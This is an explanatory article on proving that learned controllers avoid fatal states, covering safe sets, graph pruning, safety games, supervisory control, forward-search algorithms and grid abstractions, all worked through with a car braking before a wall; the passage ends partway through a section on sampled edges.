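# Safety guarantees for learned control policies that avoid fatal states under model uncertainty

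## What does it mean to guarantee that a controller avoids fatal states?

A safety guarantee for a learned controller is a mathematical proof that the controller, usually a neural network, will never bring the machine it controls into a crash or another unacceptable state. The subject draws on control theory, robotics and program verification. Testing alone cannot supply such a proof, because a network that drove well in every trial may still meet a combination of speed and distance that no trial contained, and nobody can tell from its many thousands of learned parameters what it will do there. The usual remedy is to work out beforehand which actions could make a crash unavoidable and remove them from the controller's choices, by pruning a graph of states or by an equivalent calculation.

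### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving on a straight road that ends in a wall. Its *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next, which here is the distance $d$ to the wall in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. An *action* is what the controller can choose at each moment, here how hard to brake or accelerate. Braking can reduce the speed by at most 8 m/s each second. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "brake fully below 30 metres, otherwise hold the speed". A *model* describes which states can follow a given state and action. If the controller chooses an action ten times a second, the model for full braking maps $(d, v)$ to $(d - 0.1v + 0.04,\ v - 0.8)$ as long as the car is moving.

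In *reinforcement learning* a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The standard objective is the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some methods use no model, while others fit one to past data and use it to predict what will happen. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016), in *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, consider model-based methods better suited to avoiding danger. These methods can avoid danger only as reliably as their models predict it.

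### Fatal states, and states that lead to them

Mannucci and colleagues add a *fatal function* $F$ that gives every state the value 1 (fatal) or 0 (not fatal). A fatal state is one the controller must never enter, whatever reward might follow. Their examples include a crash, an empty battery and an injury to a human user. For the car, $F = 1$ wherever $d \le 0$.

A controller that never takes an action whose next state is fatal can still reach a state where every action breaks that rule. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so the rule allows every action until the wall is about 2 metres away. But a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, which at 20 m/s is 25 metres. If it starts to brake at 2 metres, it hits the wall at about 19 m/s.

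The car had entered a *lead-to-fatal* state 23 metres earlier, one that was not yet fatal but from which a crash was certain. LaValle (2020) notes in *The region of inevitable collision* that the region of such states grows with speed. At walking pace they form a thin layer in front of the wall, but stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so they soon take up far more of the state space than the wall does. Any state from which the controller cannot avoid a lead-to-fatal state is also lead-to-fatal. For example, if a small aeroplane cannot get out of a cave once it has flown in, then every state inside the cave is lead-to-fatal, and so is every state outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid the entrance.

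A lead-to-fatal state can also have a high reward. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) simulated a gas turbine whose controller can change the fuel level, a number between 0 and 1, by 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies a damaging vibration, the "humming", by twice the new fuel level. The reward for reaching a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1 is about 3.6, close to the simulation's maximum. Yet the controller needs nine steps from there to bring the fuel down to 0.5, where the humming stops growing. By then, the humming has grown almost eighteenfold even under the best policy, and the turbine has passed the damage threshold well before that point.

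Mannucci and colleagues call a state lead-to-fatal when *all* possible futures from it run into a fatal state. Hans and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any state from which no policy can *guarantee* that nothing fatal will happen. The two agree for a car with known brakes. Suppose instead that the road may be wet, so that braking slows the car by anything between 5 and 8 m/s², and the car is doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from a wall. It would stop in 25 metres on a dry road but need 40 on a wet one. The car stops in time in some futures, so the narrower definition does not apply, but no policy can guarantee that it will, so the wider one does. The wider definition matters for guarantees, and "lead-to-fatal" has that meaning from here on.

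Several fields found these sets independently and named them differently. Roboticists took the term "inevitable collision state" from Fraichard and Asama, whose *Inevitable collision states* covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. In viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits, the term is "unviable states", and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts one of the field's algorithms to robots. Computer scientists describe a game between the controller and its environment, which the controller wins if the game never leaves the permitted states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) both use this formulation.

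| Field | States from which no policy can rule out a fatal one | States from which some policy can |
|---|---|---|
| Robot motion planning | inevitable collision states | their complement |
| Viability theory | unviable states | viability kernel |
| Safety games | losing states | winning region |
| Plant control, in Hans and colleagues | supercritical states | "critical" and "safe" states together |

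(The names in the middle column often take in the fatal states themselves. "Lead-to-fatal" leaves them out.)

The word "safe" causes more confusion than any of these. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use it for every state that is not yet a failure, so that a car rolling down a slope too steep for its engine is "safe but unviable". Here the *safe set* is the narrower thing. Write $T(s,a)$ for the set of next states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. Then

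$$S_{\text{safe}} = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ keeps } F(s_t) = 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ on every trajectory from } s \,\}$$

where a trajectory from $s$ is any sequence with $s_0 = s$ and $s_{t+1} \in T(s_t, \pi(s_t))$. For the car on a dry road this is every state with $d > v^2/16$. Every state is then fatal, lead-to-fatal or in the safe set, and never two of these at once.

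The set is useful because it has a property that control engineers call *control invariance*: from each state in it, at least one action keeps all possible next states in it too. A controller that starts inside can therefore stay inside by checking one step at a time. The earlier one-step check failed only because it tested for hitting the wall instead of leaving the safe set. Smaller sets can have the same property, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call any such set of non-fatal states a safe set; the viability kernel is the largest. Requiring safety "for all $t$" is also a strong demand. Eisele and colleagues settle for a high probability of safety over a finite number of steps, because they assume random disturbances of unlimited size, which make it impossible to guarantee safety forever.

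### Penalties, cost limits and hard avoidance

People call a learned policy "safe" for quite different reasons, and the weakest is that its reward includes a penalty for crashing. The designer subtracts points for a crash and relies on training to teach the policy to avoid it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, an agent may still choose a collision that loses it 100 points if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if it misjudges the value of states it has seldom seen. Discounting weakens the penalty further. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points and $\gamma$ is 0.9 per tenth of a second. The car at 20 m/s can enter the lead-to-fatal states 25 steps before it reaches the wall. Since $0.9^{25}$ is about 0.07, the discounted penalty is only about 72 points when the car makes the decisive mistake.

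In theory, a large enough penalty for failure is often sufficient. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where failure is avoidable, and that larger penalties do not harm optimality. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an upper bound $T_f$ on how long a system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable. The required penalty contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, which is about 14 for the car above but nearly 38,000 if failure can occur a hundred steps after the mistake. Computing the threshold usually requires knowledge that the designer lacks, and the result applies to optimal policies, which training with a neural network may never reach.

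The result also no longer holds if the designer tolerates a small risk of failure. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that stays put and one that earns a reward and then fails. With a penalty below 10 the optimal policy always fails, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 every mixture of the two actions is optimal, including certain failure, so no penalty singles out the small risk the designer intended. Many popular algorithms learn randomised policies by adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) showed that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, though large enough penalties come arbitrarily close.

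The most common alternative keeps the crash out of the reward and counts it separately, as a *cost*. Training then maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost of a run:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \ell$$

This is a constraint on an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, illustrate the consequence with a limit of 25 and a policy that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Let a cost of 100 stand for hitting the wall. The average is

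$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10,$$

comfortably within the limit, and the car has crashed ten times. It could crash in every fourth run and still comply. A stricter limit only changes the rate: a policy that crashes once in a hundred trips has a 63% chance of at least one crash over the next hundred.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured this on simulated navigation tasks by counting the time steps each run spent in violation. They ran five standard algorithms with a limit of 25 steps, and the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on the ordinary average, so their results reflect weak training more than the constraint. The clearest evidence about the constraint comes from an algorithm called CPO, which met the limit on one task with a mean of 19 steps, while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

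Guarantees that hold "with high probability" need careful reading for the same reason. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during learning meets the cost limit, but it notes that the limit applies to expected cost, so individual runs may exceed it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter variant in which each run must stay within the budget with probability 1, though this still permits a crash if its cost fits within the budget.

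*Hard avoidance* means that no trajectory the model allows ever contains a fatal state. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, state the probabilistic version, that the chance of ever visiting an unsafe state is zero. They note that because costs are never negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means that a costly run has probability zero, so they train towards zero expected cost. Their idealised method provably reaches it when the number of states is finite and a zero-cost policy exists, but the practical approximation has only local improvement guarantees. Test runs cannot confirm that a policy has reached zero, because a policy that crashes in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing a hundred runs without a crash.

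Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in safety-critical work. Civil aviation accepts a very small amount, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a probability of $10^{-9}$ as the level at which a failure counts as "extremely improbable". The two positions can be reconciled because a guarantee of hard avoidance applies to a model. In the real world, there is still a risk that the model, or something else the proof relied on, was wrong.

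### The guarantee as a conditional

With its premises written out, the guarantee reads:

A policy that takes only actions whose possible next states all lie in the safe set never enters a fatal state, provided that the start state is in the safe set, the model is sound, the fatal function marks every fatal state, and the controller measures the state correctly.

A model is *sound* when the next states it allows always include the one that really occurs. If the model is sound, a car that starts in the safe set stays there forever, because from any state in the set, the chosen action keeps every next state the model allows, including the real one, in the set. The safe set contains no fatal states, so the car never reaches one. This argument doesn't depend on how the network chooses among the remaining actions, which is why it works for learned policies.

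The guarantee therefore depends on its premises, and the car example shows what can happen when each one fails. If the car starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, no policy can stop it in time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 5 m/s² where the model assumes 8, a controller that brakes at the last permitted moment hits the wall at about 12 m/s. A brake that does not respond to the command also counts as a model error. If the fatal function omits a parked lorry, the proof still holds, but the car drives into the lorry. If the speedometer shows 18 m/s when the true speed is 20, the controller calculates a stopping distance of 20.25 metres and brakes too late, so the car hits the wall at almost 9 m/s.

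All of this applies beyond cars. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) treats assumptions in general as the conditions under which a guarantee established on a model also holds in operation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes safety conclusions depend on assumptions about dynamics, state estimation, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions. The next sections examine these conditions, beginning with how to compute a safe set when the model is a finite graph.

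## How does pruning a graph of states yield a safe policy?

If a model has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute the safe set exactly. It treats the model as a graph, in which every state is a point and every action is one or more arrows to the states that may follow. These possible next states are the action's *outcomes*. The controller picks the action but has no control over which outcome occurs. The program then prunes the graph:

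1. Mark every fatal state.
2. Remove every action that has an outcome in a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The states still unmarked at the end are the safe set, and a policy may take any action that remains in them. Every state must start with at least one action, or step 3 would mark it merely because it has none. For processes that can end, Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, add an action that loops from the final state back to itself.

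### The car on a grid

We can simplify the example of the car and the wall by measuring the distance $d$ in cells and limiting the speed $v$ to 0, 1, 2 or 3. (Real distances and speeds vary continuously, and the next section describes the extra work needed to turn them into cells without losing the guarantee.) An action lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. Any state with $d \le 0$ is fatal. A road of ten cells gives 40 non-fatal states. The car has three actions at speeds 1 and 2 but only two at speeds 0 and 3, because it can neither reverse nor go faster than 3. That makes 100 actions in all.

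In the first round, pruning removes the 15 actions that take the car straight into the wall. This leaves three states with no actions. At $(1,2)$, one cell from the wall at speed 2, the car still moves one cell if it brakes, so it hits the wall. At $(1,3)$ and $(2,3)$, it moves two cells if it brakes, so it also hits the wall.

The second round removes the seven actions that lead to one of those three states. Now $(3,3)$ has no actions left, since holding the speed hits the wall and braking leads to $(1,2)$. The third round removes the two actions that lead to $(3,3)$. Every unmarked state still has an action after that, so pruning stops. The third round was necessary even though it marked no states, because without it a car at $(6,3)$ could have held its speed and reached $(3,3)$.

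The table lists the new speeds that pruning leaves available in each state. From seven cells onwards every action survives.

| Speed | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | $d=5$ | $d=6$ | $d=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | marked, round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
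| 3 | marked, round 1 | marked, round 1 | marked, round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |

So the car needs a distance of at least 1, 2 and 4 cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3. A car that brakes from speed $v$ covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 0 = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops, so the safe set is exactly the states with $d > v(v-1)/2$. This is the grid version of the dry-road condition $d > v^2/16$.

After pruning, a learned policy can choose any surviving action. Suppose a trained network always scores the fastest action highest, and the controller takes the highest-scoring action that survived. Starting at rest ten cells from the wall, the car passes through $(9,1)$, $(7,2)$, $(4,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, where it stays. Without pruning, the car would have stayed at speed 3 from $(4,3)$ and crashed two steps later.

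### Why the surviving actions are safe, and why pruning loses no safe state

Pruning is also a calculation with numbers. Let $V(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a marked state and 0 otherwise. Start with $V = 1$ at the fatal states and 0 everywhere else, and then keep applying this *backup* to the non-fatal states:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s')$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the set of outcomes, as before. The maximum is 1 if any outcome has value 1, which corresponds to removing the action. The minimum is 1 only if every action has such an outcome, which corresponds to marking the state. The backup has no discount factor, so a crash 25 steps away counts as much as one in the next step.

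The starting values matter because the equation $V(s) = \min_a \max_{s'} V(s')$ can have several solutions. Setting $V = 1$ everywhere always solves it. The equation holds even for the parked car at $(1,0)$, since holding still leads back to $(1,0)$, which also has the value 1. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, attribute the multiple solutions to cycles like this one. They prove that a calculation starting from 0 converges to the smallest solution, which gives the value 1 only to states from which no policy can rule out reaching a fatal state.

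The actions that survive pruning are safe. When pruning stops, every unmarked state has an action left, and no remaining action can lead to a marked state, because step 2 would have removed any action that could. Every remaining action therefore leads from an unmarked state to an unmarked state, whichever outcome occurs, so the set of unmarked states is control-invariant. None of these states is fatal, because step 1 marked all the fatal ones.

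It does not matter how the policy chooses among these actions. Similarly, *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) states that, in a safety game, any strategy that never leaves the winning states wins.

Pruning also marks no more states than it has to, because from a state marked in round $k$, no policy can rule out reaching a fatal state within $k$ steps. The proof is by induction on $k$. The fatal states count as round 0, where the claim is trivially true. In a state marked in a later round $k$, every action has at least one possible outcome from an earlier round. Whichever action the policy takes, such an outcome may occur, and from there the policy cannot rule out reaching a fatal state within $k-1$ more steps. For example, pruning marks $(3,3)$ in round 2, and a car in that state crashes within two steps.

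Every marked state is therefore either fatal or lead-to-fatal, and the unmarked states are the whole safe set. Any action that pruning removed may lead to a state from which no policy can guarantee safety, so no safe policy could have used it. The argument also covers policies with memory, so a car in a marked state cannot guarantee its safety even by recording the whole history of its drive. The procedure must end because every round except the last marks at least one new state, and there are finitely many states.

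### A game against the worst outcome

In the backup, the controller takes the minimum over actions, and whatever decides the outcome takes the maximum over outcomes. Computer scientists treat the two as players in a game. The controller picks an action, an opponent picks one of its outcomes, and the opponent wins if play ever reaches a fatal state. A game in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it is called a *reachability game*, or a safety game from the controller's side. *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023) is a textbook on this family of games.

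A player's *attractor* to a target is the set of states from which that player can force the play into the target. Pruning marks the opponent's attractor to the fatal states. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states that, outside an attractor, the attracting player has no move that leads into it and the other player always has a move that stays out. The controller can therefore always stay among the unmarked states, which is control invariance again.

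The opponent is only a device for making the proof cover every outcome the model allows, however unlikely, and that can be very demanding. Suppose the brakes of the car on the grid may fail at any step, so that it keeps its old speed. The opponent can make them fail every time. Pruning then marks $(1,1)$ in the first round, $(2,1)$ in the second, and so on, until no state with a moving car remains and the only safe policy is to stay parked.

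Assuming that the brakes must eventually work does not make the car safe. Planning research often assumes *fairness*, which means that if the controller repeats an action forever in the same state, each of the action's outcomes occurs again and again. But as Schmalz and Jain point out, an opponent trying to reach a fatal state needs only finitely many steps, and fairness does not rule out any finite sequence of outcomes. On a ten-cell road, for example, fairness allows the brakes to fail ten times in a row, which is enough to crash the car.

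A less pessimistic model, in which the brakes can fail at most once per trip, lets the car drive again, but the designer must justify that assumption. The state must then also record whether the failure has happened, which doubles the number of states. After this larger graph is pruned, the car needs a safety distance of 2, 4 and 7 cells at speeds 1, 2 and 3 while the failure is still possible, and the original 1, 2 and 4 cells afterwards.

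### The same idea in factory control

Control engineers in the field of *supervisory control* developed a similar method for systems such as production lines. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, date the field's foundations to work by Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham in 1987. A supervisor watches the events that the system, or "plant", generates and decides which events may come next. It can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a customer pressing a button.

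Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine. Without a supervisor, the machine may brew before grinding any beans, or start grinding again halfway through brewing. The supervisor disables brewing until at least one grinding step is complete, and disables grinding once brewing has begun. It cannot stop anyone from pressing the coffee button or force the machine to do anything. Where a recipe allows both more grinding and the start of brewing, the supervisor leaves both enabled.

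An uncontrollable event corresponds to an outcome that the controller cannot choose. If one such event leads from a state to a marked state, the supervisor must keep the plant out of that earlier state too. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* describes the result as the largest fixed point of a repeated operation, reached in finitely many steps when a finite graph can represent the plant and its specification. This calculation stops at the same boundary as the backup above, but it starts with all the behaviour that the specification permits and removes from it, while the backup starts with the fatal states and adds to them.

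Supervisory control emphasizes permissiveness because a supervisor that disables every event it can may satisfy a safety requirement but also halt the factory. Engineers therefore look for the *maximally permissive* supervisor, which disables an event only when necessary. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any suitable supervisor exists, exactly one is maximally permissive. For pure avoidance, this is easy to see from the pruned graph, since no safe policy can use an action that pruning removed and every remaining action is safe to allow. Restricting the network to the pruned graph therefore blocks as few actions as the model permits.

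A car that stays parked ten cells from the wall is safe in this sense, even if it never completes its task. Supervisory control adds a requirement called *non-blockingness*, under which the plant must be able to complete the task from every state it can reach. A unique most permissive supervisor still exists under this requirement. Ehlers and colleagues note that the same is not generally true in reactive synthesis, the corresponding field in computer science, where a specification may also require that something eventually happens. For example, a car that must eventually reach a stop line may wait any finite number of steps, but not forever. Any rule that limits the wait could be relaxed to allow one more step, so no rule is the most permissive.

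### What pruning costs

Keeping a list of newly marked states is faster than rescanning the whole graph in every round. The program takes one state off the list, looks up the actions that may lead there, and removes them. If this leaves another state with no actions, the program marks that state and adds it to the list. Schmalz and Jain adapt this method from reachability games and name it Prop-U, for propagating unsafety. Its worst-case running time is proportional to the number of transitions, or arrows in the graph. *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) gives the same linear bound for attractors in general.

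The program often needs to examine much less than that. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) proves that the time needed to compute an attractor depends only on the arrows that lead into it. In the car example, pruning removed 24 actions without examining the other 76. On a road of a thousand cells, it would still remove only those 24.

But "linear" refers to the size of the graph, which can be enormous. Ramadge and Wonham noted in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) that the time to compute a supervisor is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. In one of their examples, two users share a resource and each is idle, waiting or using it, which gives nine states. Twenty such users would have about 3.5 billion.

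In Schmalz and Jain's experiments, Prop-U ran out of memory in its first step, while listing the fatal states. A condition such as "the truck has driven past the end of the line" is short to write down, but it holds for every possible combination of the other variables. The test problems have up to 80 whole-number variables with an upper bound of 70. If each variable could take 70 values, there would be about $10^{147}$ states, while the 12 GB of memory available has room for only about $10^{11}$, even at one bit per state.

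The standard solution is to store sets of states as formulas instead of lists. A *binary decision diagram* represents a set as a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of a state, and stores repeated parts of the chart only once. The truck condition then takes only a few questions. In the appendix to their technical report, Schmalz and Jain describe how to prune with such diagrams. The fatal condition fit into memory, but after a few backward steps the diagrams became too large as well. One likely reason is that each step makes the condition depend on more variables at once. On the grid, the fatal condition depends only on the distance, but after pruning, the boundary already depends on both the distance and the speed. A problem with 80 variables has far more ways to combine them.

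### Searching forward from one state

A designer may not need the whole safe set. Often they only need to know whether one particular state is safe, such as one that a learned policy visited shortly before it failed in a test. A program can check this by searching forward from that state.

Jain and colleagues built a search of this kind, called TarjanSafe. It tries an action, examines each outcome in the same way, and goes deeper until it finds either a fatal state or a state it is already examining. In the second case it has found a loop, and a loop without fatal states is a way to stay safe for ever. TarjanSafe delays recording the states in a loop as safe, because the safety of one may depend on others it has not finished examining. It uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm to find groups of states that can all reach one another, and declares a group safe once the search has returned to the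 state where it entered the group.

Suppose the car is at $(4,3)$ and the search tries braking first. It visits $(2,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, where holding still leads back to $(1,0)$. Together with $(4,3)$, these states form a small control-invariant set of four states, so the search can establish that $(4,3)$ is safe without exploring the rest of the road.

In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, TarjanSafe settled almost every state in a fraction of a second, often because it happened to find a safe loop early. Value iteration, which applies the backup to every state, almost always ran out of memory while still building the graph.

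TarjanSafe can also be extremely slow. Schmalz and Jain constructed a graph of layers with two states each, where every action may lead to either state in the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. The graph has no fatal states, but TarjanSafe can declare states safe only when it gets back to the start. Until then, it explores the same states again on every path that leads to them. Five layers make 12 states and 32 paths, while 40 layers make only 82 states but more than a trillion paths.

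Their own algorithm avoids this by *policy iteration*, which starts with a complete trial policy and corrects it. In the simplest version, the program follows the trial policy forward from the start state and lists every state the policy may reach. It applies the backup only to those states, then switches to actions not yet found to be unsafe. It repeats this until the policy reaches no unsafe state or the start state is found to be unsafe.

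If the first guess for the car at $(4,3)$ is "hold the speed", the program follows it to $(1,3)$ and then into the wall. It marks $(1,3)$ as lead-to-fatal because braking there would also crash the car. The corrected policy brakes at $(4,3)$ and continues through $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The program thus finds a safe policy after visiting five non-fatal states, without having to identify $(1,2)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,3)$ as lead-to-fatal.

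Policy iteration cannot get stuck the way TarjanSafe does. If a corrected policy can still reach a state already marked unsafe ($V = 1$), then somewhere on the way it steps from a state with $V = 0$ to one with $V = 1$. The policy takes such a step only when it has no better action, so the backup now marks the state it stepped from. Each pass therefore marks at least one new state, so $n$ states require at most about $n$ passes. Each pass takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions.

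The improved version, iPI, builds and checks the policy in the same pass and drops an action as soon as it finds an unsafe outcome. It still needs repeated passes because it may accept a state that leads back into a loop before finding that another state in the loop is unsafe.

| Method | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of fatal states | number of transitions | ran out of memory |
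| TarjanSafe | number of states the smallest safe policy visits | exponential | similar to iPI, except on Flappy Bird |
| iPI | number of states the smallest safe policy visits | transitions times states | almost every state within a second |

Schmalz and Jain trained a small neural network for each test problem. The problems included stacking blocks, delivering packages, balancing a pendulum and following another car. They then queried the two forward-searching algorithms on states that the networks could reach, with a limit of 15 minutes per query. TarjanSafe and iPI did not differ significantly on most problems.

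The exception was a version of the game Flappy Bird in which a bird must fly round a repeating track forever without touching an obstacle, and each flap may or may not carry it forward. Schmalz and Jain designed this version to resemble the layered graph. As the problems became harder, TarjanSafe needed exponentially more time than iPI to prove states safe. The two took about the same time to prove states unsafe, because a search can often do so long before it has tried every path.

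The choice of starting policy for iPI made little difference. The trained network's ranking of the actions was no better as a first guess than the order in which the model listed them, and sorting the actions by that ranking took extra time. This suggests that the test problems have many safe policies that are easy to find.

Forward search succeeds on these problems because a proof about one state can be far smaller than the safe set or its complement. To prove a state safe, the program must find one set of states that contains no fatal state and that some policy never leaves. To prove it unsafe, the program must find one bad outcome for each action, then one for each action in the states that follow, until every branch ends in a fatal state. Both kinds of proof were short in the test problems. Marking the whole unsafe region means processing every fatal state and everything that leads to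 it, including vast numbers of states that the system could never reach from its current one. Forward search would lose much of this advantage on a problem where safe loops are very long or danger appears only after thousands of steps.

Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for deciding safety in their setting, but they compared it only with their own alternatives and TarjanSafe. They did not test goal-reaching planners, although their technical report shows how to translate the problem for them. The translation adds an artificial goal as one extra outcome of every action in a non-fatal state, and it turns fatal states into dead ends. Under the fairness assumption, a policy is certain to reach the goal exactly when it never enters a fatal state.

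A forward search also produces less than pruning does. It determines whether one state is safe and, if so, finds one policy that keeps the system safe, but it doesn't list all the actions a network may choose from. To allow a network the same freedom as the pruned graph, a controller would have to run a search for every outcome of every action the network proposes, unless it had stored the answer from an earlier search. An answer within a second is fast enough for testing a policy before use, but the car in these examples has to choose an action ten times a second.

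## How are guarantees obtained when states are continuous?

Pruning needs a finite list of states, but a real car's distance and speed vary continuously. Engineers deal with this in three ways. They can divide the state space into finitely many cells and prune a graph of those cells. They can calculate, for each state, how close to the wall the car would come under the best possible driving. Or they can define a safe set with a formula and prove that the brakes are always strong enough to keep the car inside it.

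The car is a good test case because the right answer is known. With maximum braking $b$, it needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s with $b = 8$ m/s². A method is therefore unsafe if it permits 20 m/s with 24 metres left, and more cautious than necessary if it forbids that speed with 40 metres left.

### Cutting the state space into cells

In a *tiling*, each cell covers a small range of distances and speeds. The program marks every cell that contains a fatal state. For each cell and action, it draws an edge to every cell that the action could lead to from any state in the starting cell, and then it prunes the graph as before. At run time, the controller looks up its current cell and takes any action that remains after pruning. Mannucci and colleagues also use a tiling in the drone and aircraft simulations that the next section describes.

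The edges must *over-approximate* the real motion, meaning that the graph includes every transition a real state can make and may include others that none can. The guarantee then carries over from cells to states. If the car is in an unmarked cell and takes a surviving action, the graph has an edge to the cell containing its real next state. That cell must be unmarked, because otherwise pruning would have removed the action. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, state this result for systems that combine smooth motion, sudden jumps and randomness.

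One way to find the edges is to simulate the centre of a cell and add a margin to cover the cell's other states. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) computes the margin from a *Lipschitz constant*, a number $L$ such that two states that differ by at most $r$ in every coordinate have next states that differ by at most $Lr$. For the car's full-braking step to $(d - 0.1v + 0.04,\ v - 0.8)$, $L = 1.1$. The centre of the cell with distances from 30 to 31 metres and speeds from 20 to 21 m/s moves to 28.49 metres and 19.7 m/s. Every state in the cell is within 0.5 of the centre in each coordinate, so every next state is within $1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ of that point in each coordinate. This gives a box from 27.94 to 29.04 metres and from 19.15 to 20.25 m/s. The box overlaps six cells, so braking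 from this cell gets six edges.

This grid is sound but useless, because pruning marks every cell. A car at 20.9 m/s is still moving at 20.1 m/s after one step of braking, so some of the six edges lead to cells with the same range of speeds. The opponent from the previous section can choose such an edge every time. On the graph, the car then brakes forever without slowing down and reaches the wall from any distance.

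### Cell size and time step

Better-chosen cells solve this problem. If each speed cell is 0.8 m/s wide, one step of braking lowers the car's speed by exactly one cell. A car at rest needs its own cell, because otherwise the opponent could make a parked car creep forward.

The graph still overestimates the stopping distance. It records only which cell the car is in, so it must allow for the car being at the edge nearest the wall, and this rounds the distance covered in each step up to a whole number of cells. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 steps. The car moves at most 4 centimetres in the last step, but with 1-metre cells the graph allows for a whole metre. The rounded steps add up to 37 metres. The cell next to the wall is also marked because it contains $d = 0$, so the graph permits 20 m/s only from 38 metres.

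The table shows how this distance depends on the grid, for a 100-metre road and speeds up to 24 m/s. The edges are exact, and the speed cells always match the time step.

| Distance cell | Time step | Number of cells | 20 m/s permitted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.1 s | 3,100 | 38 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 s | 31,000 | 26.1 m |
| 0.01 m | 0.1 s | 310,000 | 25.01 m |
| 1 m | 0.01 s | 30,100 | 251 m, so nowhere on this road |

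In the last row, shortening the time step makes the result much worse because rounding happens once per step and there are ten times as many steps. The total error grows with the cell width divided by the time step, so the cells have to shrink faster than the steps do. With longer steps, though, the controller has to wait longer to react, and the program could miss a fast drone's collision with a thin obstacle between two steps unless it checks the whole path.

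Halving the cell width in every direction multiplies the number of cells by four in two dimensions and by 64 in six. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) proposes changing the coordinates instead, which can take less computation. For the car, we could replace the distance $d$ by $h = d - v^2/16$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Full braking leaves $h$ unchanged, so a car braking fully stays in the same $h$ cell and the rounding errors no longer accumulate. According to the paper, in extreme cases no grid works in the original coordinates but a simple one does after the change.

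### Edges from samples

For many nonlinear systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one cell can reach another. Programs therefore either over-approximate the set of cells reachable from each cell, or simulate a few points from each cell and draw edges to the cells where those points land. Sampling is much faster, but it can miss edges.

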